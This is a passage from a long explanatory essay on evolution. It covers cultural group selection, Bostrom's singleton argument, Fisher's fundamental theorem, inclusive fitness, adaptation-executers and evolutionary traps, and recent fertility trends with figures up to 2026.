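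The speed of the process depends on how often groups disappear. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated this in 1995 from accounts of warfare in New Guinea, where the survivors of a defeated group often joined other groups. They concluded that a useful custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups. Invented figures show why. If 10% of the groups without a custom disappear in each 25-year generation, beyond the losses among groups that have it, the custom needs about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years, to go from 10% of groups to 90%. If the difference is 20%, it needs about 500 years. When groups also disappear for reasons unrelated to their customs, chance can slow the process or reverse it.

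This is fast enough to have contributed to the growth of states over the past 10,000 years, but too slow to explain how institutions such as compulsory schooling spread across much of the world in about two centuries. To explain those, the theory has to rely on imitation, which can also be explained without competition between groups.

### Objections and tests

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked group selection in a 2012 essay, arguing among other things that customs don't arise from random mutations, because people invent them on purpose. Supporters of group selection reply that customs change slowly and in small steps. Among peoples who speak Tupi languages in South America, cultural traits usually changed fewer than five times in 10,000 years, which would be surprising if each generation redesigned its society. But slow change shows only that people inherit customs, not that competition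 between groups decided which ones lasted.

In *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, a comment on Pinker's essay, Tooby (2012) complains that "group selection" has had so many meanings that people who use it talk past one another. He adds that nobody has established a clear case of a human genetic trait that selection opposes within groups but favours between them. He also doubts that cooperation usually requires sacrifice. In his example, a one-dollar lottery ticket returns one dollar on average and a four-dollar ticket returns sixteen, so four people with a dollar each all gain by pooling their money.

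Tooby's point about genes does not apply to cultural group selection, which is a theory about customs. The lottery is a better objection, because many institutions do benefit the people who take part. Self-interest can explain why people keep such an institution once their neighbours have it, but it explains less well why one society has the institution and another does not, or which of several workable arrangements will spread.

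If competition between culturally different groups shaped norms of cooperation, people should be more willing to cooperate with groups culturally close to their own. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction of the theory with 16 short stories in which someone could help a stranger from a particular group or avoid harming one, and asked people whether they approved. When *F*<sub>ST</sub> between the two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance of approval fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect, as expected if much of the selection occurred through warfare.

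The result fits the theory but is not conclusive. Cultural difference and geographic distance were so closely correlated (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew answer that raiding norms, the best predictor, were the least closely tied to distance. The stories were also hypothetical, and one people, the Rendille, did not fit the pattern. They were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, probably because they are few and need the stronger Samburu as allies. This preference looks more like a deliberate policy than a product of selection.

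Handley and Mathew consider a study of firms the most direct earlier support for the theory. It found that cooperation within firms increased when competition between firms increased. Evidence from cities is less favourable. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* found that helpfulness varied greatly among the suburbs of a single city, which suggests that cultural group selection doesn't work at the scale of a whole city. The variation might reflect different norms in each suburb, but people may also be less helpful where life is harder.

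Beheim and Bell (2024) point out in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* that the condition *F*<sub>ST</sub> × *b* > *c* assumes fixed costs and benefits. The payoff from a behaviour often depends on how many others do the same thing. Jumping a queue brings angry protests where it is rare but may be the normal way to get served where it is common. In some models with payoffs that vary in this way, larger differences between groups make a beneficial custom less likely to spread. Two very different peoples may also gain more from trading than from fighting, so a high *F*<sub>ST</sub> alone doesn't predict hostility.

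### What competition between societies favours

Even if the theory is right, the customs that spread are those that help a group grow, win wars or attract imitators, and these need not improve its members' lives. Turkana raiding, for example, takes a great deal of cooperation, because an average raiding party has 315 men, most of whom are not close relatives. Raiding also accounts for about half of all deaths among Turkana men, while violence between Turkana accounts for about 1%.

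Farming is a much larger example. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that it spread largely through competition. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move or take up farming, or they died. Few people would have chosen this outcome, but nobody could make the decision for everyone.

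The historian and complexity scientist Peter Turchin applies similar reasoning to empires. He argues that their institutions for large-scale cooperation helped them defeat and absorb their neighbours. Sometimes the institutions that win are also the ones people want. Democracies have replaced many autocracies over the past two centuries, and one reason may be that they are more likely to win their wars. On this account, dictatorships would have gained in the same way if they had fought better.

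Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) argue in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* that this kind of competition also caused today's environmental crises. A group that learns to extract more from its surroundings can grow, and a larger group can develop more powerful ways to extract. The largest settlement had about 1,000 people when farming began, and the largest city now has about 25 million. Rules that protect a resource usually come later, as limits on whaling came after whalers had reduced the number of whales.

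In models, cultural group selection can produce rules against overusing a resource if each group controls its own territory. A village that overfishes its own lake goes hungry, while its more careful neighbours still have fish. But all countries share the atmosphere, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with every rival.

### A civilisation without rivals

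Waring and colleagues conclude that selection among groups cannot produce the institutions needed to manage the whole planet. They make the same point against the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life on Earth has evolved to regulate its environment. Complex self-regulation evolves when better-regulated systems in a population replace the others, but the Earth is not part of a population of competing planets. In the Price equation, the between-group term is zero when there is only one group.

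The introduction to a 2024 collection of papers, *Evolution and sustainability*, calls this the "one planet problem" and describes it as important and controversial. It contrasts the argument with the more hopeful view of the ecologist Erle Ellis, who points out that many past societies transformed themselves to meet environmental challenges and that present societies are more capable. The two views are compatible if the argument is only about selection. People can foresee a danger and act on it, which selection cannot do. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, without any selection among planets. Selection among countries can still make such agreements harder to reach and keep, because a country gains by leaving the cost to others.

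The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that having no rivals could be an advantage. He imagines a future in which people can copy their minds onto computers. Some might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until nothing conscious was left. Others might give up humour, art and friendship to work without pause. If either group were more productive, it could multiply and displace people who valued consciousness or leisure for their own sake. He does not predict this, but he sees no good reason to rule it out.

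Bostrom's remedy is to change what succeeds, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of thinking to programs and subsidising ways of life worth keeping. A single country that did this would fall behind countries that did not, so selection would then act between countries. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that included its own enforcement. Since it would have no competitors, it could adopt policies that reduced its output without falling behind.

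Selection would continue inside a singleton, because parties, firms and ways of life would still compete. Bostrom accepts that the singleton would have to regulate them so that none could overthrow its rules. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Will Design Escape Selection?* that complex organisations decay over time, and that a world government strong enough to control competition would slowly decay too, bringing civilisation down with it. Rivals can usually replace a failing firm or state, but a singleton would have no rivals. This is a serious objection, though all the evidence about decay comes from organisations that had rivals, so nobody knows how quickly a world government would decay or how well it could repair itself.

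Assadi thinks three things could stop competition from dominating: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or weapons and defences that made conquest very difficult. If we give each an even chance, assuming the ones before it fail, the chance that all three fail is one in eight. Strong cooperation would probably count as a singleton on Bostrom's broad definition, so the real alternative to a singleton is strong defence, which would let many societies live as they liked without fear of invasion. Bostrom would still see a loss if those societies survived but more single-minded ones took all the unclaimed resources, including those in space.

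None of these routes would make a global civilisation an adaptation. It might last a very long time because it had good institutions or lucky circumstances, but the failure of other global civilisations that lacked those institutions would not be the reason it had them. Selection of this kind would require a population of civilisations, perhaps on different planets, that founded new ones resembling themselves.

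### Rewarding groups of scientists

Institutions already change what succeeds on a smaller scale. In science, universities mostly hire and promote individuals for their own publications, citations and grants. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2023) describes two imaginary candidates for a job. Amber has six papers, over 170 citations and a major grant, while Kotrina has two papers, 50 citations and a modest grant. Most committees would choose Amber.

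But Amber doesn't check her code, uses dubious methods to get publishable results and takes credit for her students' ideas. Other scientists will waste time building on her false findings. Kotrina works carefully, shares her materials and helps colleagues with their research. Much of her contribution appears in other people's records, so a committee that counts only each candidate's own output may choose the one who does less for science. Selecting Muir's most productive hens raised the same problem.

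Tiokhin and colleagues suggest making promotion or rewards depend partly on how well a whole department does. Universities could also create permanent posts for statisticians and others whose main job is to improve their colleagues' work. Another approach is to reduce competition within a group by sharing resources more equally or awarding some grants by lottery. If scientists can't improve their odds, they have less reason to cut corners to beat a colleague.

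Rewarding groups has problems of its own. Departments can manipulate a measure of group success just as individuals manipulate citation counts. Small teams have tended to produce more disruptive ideas than large ones, so a system that favoured big collaborations could lose some of the most original work. Larger groups are also better at harming their competitors. Tiokhin and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet enough evidence to recommend specific policies.

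Making groups compete instead of individuals also leaves some problems that only a rule binding all the groups can solve. Many professional hockey players did not want to wear helmets, for fear of losing their competitive edge. Judging players by their team's results would not have helped, because the teams were competing too, so the league had to make helmets compulsory.

### From "selected" to "good"

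The English philosopher Herbert Spencer wrote in 1851 that "Progress, therefore, is not an accident, but a necessity". He expected humanity to become better suited to social life, mainly because people would strengthen their faculties through use and pass the improvement on to their children. Biologists now reject that account of inheritance. But Spencer also coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and many readers came to think that natural selection guaranteed progress.

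The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender and a friend of Spencer's, replied in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He thought the word "fittest" was partly to blame, because it sounds like "best". Fitness depends on conditions, and if the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley accepted that evolution might explain how people came to have both good and evil tendencies, but he denied that it gave any reason to prefer the good ones, since "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist".

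The following year he compared society to a garden. Its plants would lose to weeds outside the wall, but they flourish inside because the gardener changes the conditions under which they compete. Bostrom's taxes and subsidies would also change the conditions of competition. Bostrom gives an example similar to the lichens, in which a plague kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call the result good.

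Life has produced minds, and societies have become larger and more knowledgeable, but this history doesn't establish that evolution tends towards progress. Bostrom argues that observers would find such a history behind them even if it were extremely rare. If life died out before producing intelligence on 99.9% of the planets where it began, all observers would still live on the remaining 0.1%, so their own past can't show that the rise of intelligence was likely. Even a reliable trend in the past might not continue.

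Condemning something because of how it was selected is equally mistaken. Even if loyalty and fair dealing among neighbours spread because they helped some peoples defeat others, people can value both and still object to the raids.

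## Do organisms behave as if they were maximising fitness?

Biologists often say that animals maximise their fitness. They may mean that selection raises the average fitness of a population, that evolved organisms act as if they were trying to maximise their own fitness, or that organisms actually have fitness as a goal. These claims are separate, and a case that fits one can contradict another. In the bacterial cultures that collapsed, selection favoured the cheats because they outgrew the cooperators around them, yet the culture's average fitness fell below replacement.

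### Average fitness

In 1930 Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He thought it was comparable to the second law of thermodynamics, according to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*. Under the theorem, selection raises average fitness by an amount equal to the heritable variance in fitness, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

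Suppose half the organisms in an asexual population leave three offspring each and the other half leave one. The average is two, so the relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5. Both are 0.5 away from the mean of 1, so the variance is 0.25. In the next generation, the first type makes up three quarters of the population and the average number of offspring is 2.5, an increase of 25%.

Price showed that Fisher's theorem is correct but covers only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes directly. Fisher had put everything else under the heading "deterioration of the environment", and an organism's environment includes the other members of its population. Geneticists at first took the theorem to guarantee that populations always become fitter, because a variance can't be negative. Decades later, models showed that average fitness can fall, and many geneticists dismissed the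 theorem. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) credits Price with clearing up the confusion.

Gardner's example is selfishness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that selfish organisms always leave 0.2 more offspring than selfless ones, but everyone's fitness falls as selfishness spreads. If *p* is the selfish share, selfless organisms leave 2 − *p* offspring and selfish ones leave 2.2 − *p*. When half the population is selfish, the two types leave 1.5 and 1.7 offspring, and the average is 1.6. One generation of selection raises the selfish share to about 53%. If each type's fitness stayed the same, this would raise the average to 1.606, as the theorem predicts. But each type now does worse because it has more selfish neighbours, so the average falls to 1.575. It keeps falling until everyone is selfish and leaves 1.2 offspring, compared with 2 in a wholly selfless population.

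Wright recognised early that selection can have this effect. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* gives the general rule for two types, A and B. As A's share rises, average fitness changes at the rate

(*W*<sub>A</sub> − *W*<sub>B</sub>) + the average change in each type's own fitness.

A spreads when the part in brackets is positive, but the other part can be negative and larger in magnitude. In the example, the two parts are 0.2 and −1.

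Average fitness can also fall when organisms don't affect one another, if several genes interact, as the Australian statistician P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964. For example, organisms with the allele combinations AB or ab might leave two offspring, while those with Ab or aB leave one. Suppose 75% of a population has a good combination, split equally between AB and ab, so the average is 1.75. Selection favours the good combinations, and organisms that have them make about 86% of the parental contributions to the next generation. But when AB mates with ab, and the genes are on different chromosomes, half of the young get a bad combination. Only 68% of the next generation has a good one, and the average falls to 1.68.

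According to *A simple completion*, most mathematical population geneticists now accept that Fisher's theorem is true but doubt its biological significance, because it leaves out part of the change in average fitness. Price was disappointed that it "does not say more". Gardner thinks the partial result is the useful one. In the selfishness example, evolution moves away from the selfless population even though it has the highest average fitness, so we can predict the direction of evolution from which individuals do better than their neighbours, but not from the average. He concludes that the models in which average fitness falls refuted only the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species. This defends the theorem well, but it gives up the claim that selection always raises average fitness.

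### Organisms as apparent maximisers

In the wholly selfish population, an organism that became selfless would leave 1.0 offspring instead of 1.2. Each organism is therefore doing the best it can given what the others do, although all would do better if none were selfish. Game theorists call such behaviour a best response. Biologists who say that evolved organisms act as if maximising fitness usually need "maximising" in this sense.

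Gardner defends a cautious version of the claim. An organism can look designed for fitness without achieving the highest fitness possible, just as you can still tell what a broken watch was for. Where relatives interact, he argues, organisms appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own. Animals with an allele for helping may have many young because their relatives also carry the allele and help them. Helpers then tend to have high personal fitness, even though each act of helping lowers it.

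Grafen has tried to give the idea a mathematical basis by proving links between the Price equation and the formal theory of optimisation. He thinks the results support a general expectation that organisms come close to maximising inclusive fitness. Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, admires the project but argues that it cannot support this expectation. Grafen's framework assumes that there is no mutation, and without mutation no complex adaptation can build up. It also makes no assumptions about how genes interact, so the proofs would hold even if those interactions severely limited what selection could achieve. Biologists therefore have to find out by observation how close real organisms come to an optimum.

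Birch thinks much of the dispute over inclusive fitness comes from expecting one concept to serve two purposes. The first is to predict how allele frequencies will change in the next generation. The second is to provide a standard for what counts as an improvement to an organism, and that standard must stay valid throughout the long evolution of a complex trait. An allele's growth rate serves the first purpose well, but it can't serve the second because it isn't a property of an organism.

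He imagines a social strategy that evolves in three stages. Selection first improves what the animal does for itself, then increases the help it gives relatives, and finally reduces how much of its own reproduction it loses by helping. Personal reproduction is the wrong measure of what selection favours in the second stage, when selection favours changes that reduce it, and the recipients' reproduction is the wrong measure in the first and third. Inclusive fitness is the right measure in all three, provided each mutation changes behaviour only slightly.

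This condition matters because calculating inclusive fitness means crediting each benefit to the animal that caused it, which is sometimes impossible. An animal that gives an alarm call reveals its own position, so it gains less from other animals' calls. The value of a call then depends on whether the hearer has called too. But suppose a mutation raises the probability of calling by only 0.01, a case of what biologists call weak selection. The mutation's effects on the caller and on each hearer are proportional to 0.01, while the effect that requires both animals to have the mutation is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, and can be ignored.

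Fisher thought that most adaptation happens in such small steps because a small random change is more likely to be an improvement than a large one. Similarly, someone who turns the knob of a microscope at random has nearly an even chance of improving the focus if the turn is tiny, but a large turn will probably overshoot. Later work showed that very small improvements often disappear by chance, and that the first steps towards an optimum tend to be larger than Fisher thought. Weak selection is therefore a better assumption when a trait is being refined than when it first evolves.

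Lehmann and Rousset (2020), in *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, proved that in a population no mutant can invade, each individual appears to maximise its own inclusive fitness if selection is weak. This does not hold in general if selection is strong. An allele's success depends on how often its carriers live among other carriers, which depends partly on events in earlier generations. A strongly favoured allele changes that pattern as it spreads, and no individual controls the change.

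Under weak selection the pattern is effectively fixed. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, give a formula for a simple population in which groups of *N* adults exchange a fraction *m* of their young:

*r* = (1 − *m*) / (1 − *m* + *Nm*).

With ten adults in a group, relatedness is about 0.47 if a tenth of the young migrate and about 0.09 if half do. An individual can't change these figures, so a biologist can treat them as given and ask which behaviour would be best. But Lehmann and colleagues found no simple goal that fits individual behaviour in general. Under weak selection, individuals in their model act as if they cared about their own payoff, what the group would get if everyone acted as they do, and doing better than their neighbours.

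Biologists still disagree about which offspring to count in an organism's fitness. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions have argued that inclusive fitness leaves out every offspring that an organism owes to help from others. By that definition, a termite queen's inclusive fitness would be zero, because she cannot reproduce without workers, and selection could never favour becoming a queen. They propose "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an organism's own offspring and adds its effects on relatives. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that the standard measure leaves out only the effects of help above or below the population average, so it still counts the offspring that a queen produces with average help.

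They also object that the folk measure credits some offspring to both the helper and the animal it helped. Among full siblings, it would favour helping whenever *b* > *c*, but the correct condition is *b*/2 > *c*. Fromhage and Jennions recognise this problem and correct for it by asking what would change if only the actor behaved differently. According to Wild and West, the correct predictions this gives are the same as those of inclusive fitness, so there is little reason to replace inclusive fitness.

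### Why the approximation is useful

Behavioural ecologists predict what an animal would do if it were maximising fitness in its circumstances, then compare the prediction with what it actually does. Gardner says that a large mismatch usually means the researcher has missed something about the animal's biology. Critics complain that this method never considers whether the animal is badly adapted. Gardner answers that the method is a way of finding things out, and that the hypothesis of bad adaptation makes no specific prediction. His answer is reasonable as long as nobody treats the method's popularity as proof that animals are close to optimal.

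Inclusive-fitness theory makes some predictions that are far from obvious. Wild and West describe a model in which young animals either stay in the group where they were born or leave, and a fraction μ of those that leave die on the way. Leaving lowers an animal's own chance of survival but frees a place for a relative. If a group of asexual organisms never gains or loses members through migration, all its members eventually descend from one ancestor, so relatedness is 1. The inclusive-fitness gain from a slight tendency to leave is then proportional to 1 − μ. This is positive unless every leaver dies, so some dispersal should evolve even if nine out of ten leavers die.

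Lehmann and Rousset compare the approximation to Newton's mechanics, which is not exactly true but was accurate enough to land people on the Moon. The comparison is fair to the method, although engineers usually know how large the errors in Newton's mechanics are, and biologists seldom know how large the approximation's errors are for an animal in the wild.

### Adaptation-executers

An animal can act as if it were maximising fitness without representing fitness. One well-known prediction is that a forager should leave a patch when its rate of finding food there drops to the average for the area, and many animals roughly do this. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) point out in *The Past Explains the Present* that this prediction led biologists to ask how an animal could know the average rate or recognise different kinds of patch. The answers concern memory, perception and appetite, and none requires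 the animal to estimate how many descendants it will have.

Tooby and Cosmides, an anthropologist and a psychologist, think it is a mistake to infer the goals of organisms from the "goal" of evolution. Some parts of the mind do seek goals, as when a hungry animal looks for food until it is no longer hungry. Selection can be confused with this because it keeps improving traits over many generations, but it works on a population rather than inside one animal. In a later statement, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they concluded that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation-executer responds in the ways that selection shaped, whether or not those responses now raise its fitness.

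These responses can be flexible. In one species of cleaner fish, individuals usually begin life as females, and a female becomes a male when she is the largest fish in her group. The adaptation is the rule connecting size to sex, which produces different behaviour in different fish. The fish only have to respond to the relative size of their companions, without working out which sex would leave more young.

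A mechanism for maximising fitness directly would have to solve a much harder problem. A bird choosing between two nest sites cannot observe how many grandchildren it would have from each. The result comes too late to affect the choice, and the bird never finds out what would have happened at the other site. It has to rely on what it can detect now, such as thick cover or a predator. Selection can link these cues to reproduction because many thousands of the bird's ancestors made similar choices, and those that responded well to the cues left more young.

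The responses therefore fit past conditions. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, observes that any description of an adaptation includes, at least implicitly, the features of the past environment it fits. An adaptation-executer and a fitness-maximiser may behave identically while the environment stays the same, but they can behave differently when a cue that used to go with reproduction no longer does.

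### Evolutionary traps

Biologists call such a situation an evolutionary trap if it leads animals to prefer something that harms their survival or reproduction. One of the best-known examples comes from Dongara in Western Australia. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* reports that the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were working there in September 1981 when they saw male jewel beetles flying a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. Two of the males landed on a beer bottle and tried to mate with it.

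The researchers then set out four bottles. Within 30 minutes two of them had attracted beetles, and six males eventually mounted the glass. According to WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), none left until the researchers removed them, and another male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. The bottles had long been dry, so beer did not attract the beetles. The shiny brown glass, with its small bumps, probably attracted them because it resembles a female's wing covers. For most of the species' history, large, shiny, brown objects on the ground were probably almost always females.

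The test was small, and all four bottles were of the same kind, so it doesn't show which feature of the glass mattered. It also doesn't show whether the male has offspring as a goal, since a male with that goal might also mistake a bottle for a female. But the behaviour gives no reason to suppose such a goal, because a simple response to colour and texture explains why the male lands and stays.

Mayflies show more clearly how a cue works. They recognise water by its reflected light, which is horizontally polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal plane. Asphalt polarises light in the same way. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes a field study at a bridge where lamps attracted swarms of mayflies and the females laid eggs on the road. They laid most where the polarised light was generally strongest, directly under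 the brightest lamps. Eggs on a road can't develop, but adult mayflies live so briefly that a female has no chance to learn this.

A parasite can fall into the same trap through its host. Some worms grow inside mantises but must return to water as adults. Infected mantises are drawn to horizontally polarised light, which leads them to jump into pools. In a field experiment reported in *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, infected mantises walked on asphalt roads more often than on cement ones. Asphalt polarises light about as strongly as the permanent pools where the worms can survive.

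Selection should act strongly against such mistakes. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* cites evidence that urban moths have evolved to be less attracted to artificial light. But this takes generations, and a trapped population may collapse first if its response to the cue is too rigid to change. Conservationists can help sooner by using the same cues to guide animals to safety. For example, lights placed at the water's surface can draw insects away from a bridge and back to the river to lay their eggs.

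### Could a flexible learner pursue fitness itself?

Mayflies are an easy case for Tooby and Cosmides because they have little opportunity to learn. Other biologists thought that more flexible animals came closer to pursuing fitness. The primatologist Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species might come from applying a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances. In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990), the biologist Richard Alexander argued that selection can produce an ability to weigh costs and benefits in reproductive terms. An animal with this ability could compare imagined courses of action without being aware that reproduction was at stake. It might seek status because status tends to lead to power, then to wealth, and then to what it needs to raise young.

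Tooby and Cosmides reply that a rule such as Dunbar's describes a result without explaining how an animal achieves it. If organisms did whatever raised fitness in each new situation, they would need to inherit only the instruction to do so. But a real learner needs feedback, such as taste, pain or the reactions of companions, and past selection determined which of these feel good or bad. They argue that even conscious planning depends on sorting new situations into categories that mattered to the animal's ancestors.

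Alexander is right that learning can prevent many mistakes. A rat that falls ill after eating a new food will avoid that food, even though its ancestors never encountered it. But the rat learns because it feels ill, so it would not learn to avoid a tasteless substance that made it sterile without other symptoms. Learning brings behaviour closer to maximising fitness only where the consequences an animal can feel still correlate with reproductive success.

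An organism could still have fitness as a goal, since an animal that understood reproduction well enough might come to value it for its own sake. But selection would favour that goal over simpler ones only if it changed the animal's behaviour in ways that left more descendants. When food, safety and mating reliably led to offspring, ancestors that wanted those things would have done just as well without understanding why they mattered.

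## Do people want what evolution selected for?

Humans are the only known species whose members can understand fitness and decide whether to pursue it. Hardly anyone treats it as a goal, although many people want children and nearly everyone wants things that used to lead to having them. Hunger, lust, the desire for status and the love of one's children are proxy motives. They tended to raise our ancestors' fitness, but people want food, sex, status and their children's wellbeing for their own sake.

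### Why people have proxy motives

For almost all of human history nobody had the concept of a gene, and selection cannot favour a desire that no brain can form. This is only part of the explanation, because people have long known that children lead to grandchildren. A desire for as many grandchildren as possible would have tracked fitness much better than a taste for sugar does, yet few people organise their lives around maximising their number of grandchildren.

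Like the bird choosing between nest sites, people make choices that affect how many grandchildren they will have before any are born, so the eventual number can't guide those choices. Even with a desire for descendants, people would have needed hunger, fear, lust and affection for infants, and once they had those, the desire would have added very little.

A desire for descendants would also have been hard to build. Genes can make a tongue that responds to sugar and connect it to pleasure, but no sense organ detects descendants. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that genes cannot reliably make every adult want something so abstract, whatever environment they grow up in. "Cannot" may be too strong, but there was little selection pressure for anything so complicated.

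Sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children, because an infant dies if nobody looks after it. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, therefore lists three desires: to have sex, to have children and to take care of them. All three have always competed with other aims. Anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, and 54 of them ended in infanticide. Foragers must carry small children long distances and generally want fewer of them than farmers, whose children soon start to work. People therefore limited family size long before modern contraception, which has made doing so far easier and more humane.

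### Birth rates in 2025 and 2026

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The world's rate was about 5 in 1950, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the current rate at 2.25. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its size without migration, or slightly more where many children die.

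The table gives recent fertility figures for eight countries. The first three are United Nations estimates published by the bank MUFG (2026). They include the only one of the world's 20 largest economies still above 2.1. The Mexican figure comes from Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think* (Pielke, 2025) reports the next three from a talk by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde. The last comes from The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026).

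| Country | Children per woman | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 2.27 | 2026 estimate |
| Indonesia | 2.08 | 2026 estimate |
| India | 1.93 | 2026 estimate |
| Mexico | 1.6 | 2023 |
| Turkey | 1.48 | reported June 2025 |
| Iran | 1.44 | reported June 2025 |
| Colombia | 1.06 | reported June 2025 |
| South Korea | 0.9 | July–September 2026 |

South Korean births had risen for 27 months in a row by September 2026, but Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) reports that deaths still exceeded births by 4,705 that month. At a steady fertility rate of 0.9 children per woman, each generation would be less than half the size of the one before. According to the Pew Research Center, Africa is the only region with fertility above replacement level, at about 4.0 children per woman.

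Global fertility may already have fallen below the replacement rate. In August 2026 Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argued that it probably had, because they put the global replacement rate nearer 2.20. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* notes that the United Nations' central projection puts this another two decades away. The gap is only a few hundredths of a child, within the margin of error.

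Contraception is part of the explanation, since it lets people have sex without having children. But many people who become parents now stop at one or two children. Geruso and Spears calculate that childlessness explains only 38% of the fall in lifetime births in the rich countries they studied, and smaller families explain the rest. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, think income and the cost of raising children are less important than a broader shift in people's priorities.

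How much people want children may depend on seeing other people's children. *The Empathy Channel in Fertility* (Galiani and Sosa, 2026) presents a model in which each birth makes others want a baby more, so falling births reduce the desire further. The paper estimates that this effect accounts for about 13% of the decline in births, with a range of 3% to 33%.

Selection depends on relative fitness, so low birth rates alone don't show that people neglect their fitness. The better test is whether people who have few children would have left more descendants if they'd had more children.

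### Do small families pay off later?

People who have fewer children might not leave fewer descendants. Parents with two children can spend more on each than parents with six, and if those two become rich and have large families of their own, their parents could end up with more great-grandchildren than the parents of six. Several theorists have built models in which small families leave more descendants in this way.

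Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the idea in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using records of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace these people's descendants to the end of 2009. The cohort's parents had 3.2 children on average, and the cohort members had 1.7.

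Small families did bring social success. Cohort members who grew up in families of seven or more children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower than those from families of one or two, even after the researchers adjusted for the parents' social position. Their adult family income was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The advantage was greatest when the parents were already well off, and it persisted, more weakly, among the parents' great-grandchildren.

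Small families brought no such advantage in reproduction. The grandchildren and great-grandchildren of parents with few children were no more likely to survive or marry, and they did not have more children. To compare whole family lines, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have and multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member. For example, a woman whose children are past childbearing and whose four grandchildren are each expected to have one more child would score 4 × ¼ × 1 = 1.

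This score rose in a straight line with the number of children a cohort member had, even for the largest families. Some of this rise is unsurprising, since people with more children have more chances of grandchildren. But the line should have bent downwards if children from large families had gone on to have far fewer children themselves.

Nobody can add children to families at random, as Perrins added chicks to swifts' nests, so people who had many children may have been healthier or keener on family life than people who had few. The line may therefore overstate what a typical Swede would have gained from another child. The study also covers only one part of a country with a generous welfare state, and small families may have done better in harsher times. *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, which uses church registers from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, reports that mothers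 faced a trade-off between the number of their children and how well those children did.

The Swedish result fits the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's argument that people evolved to strive for whatever wealth and status their culture recognises, and to limit their families when children get in the way. For most of history this would have increased fitness, because a family's wealth and standing helped its children survive and have children of their own. In a modern rich country nearly all children survive, and few adults are too poor to have children. Parents still limit their families to give each child a better start, although this no longer leads to more descendants.

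### Will selection restore a stronger desire for children?

If people who want more children have more, and the desire is partly genetic, selection should strengthen that desire. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* suggests that selection now favours people who consciously want children, because a strong sex drive no longer guarantees having them.

Heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share fewer of their alleles. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews such studies, most of which put the heritability of family size in modern populations between 0.2 and 0.4. In one Danish study, it was close to zero among women born before birth rates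 began to fall, and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall. Selection had probably removed most genetic differences that affected family size under the old conditions. When conditions changed, genetic differences that previously had little effect on family size, such as those that influence how much someone wants a third child, began to matter.

Collins and Page put these estimates into a formula that animal breeders use. Let *f* be the average number of children per woman, *θ* the average size of the family that a child grows up in, and *h*² the heritability. Then

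change in *f* per generation = *h*²(*θ* − *f*).

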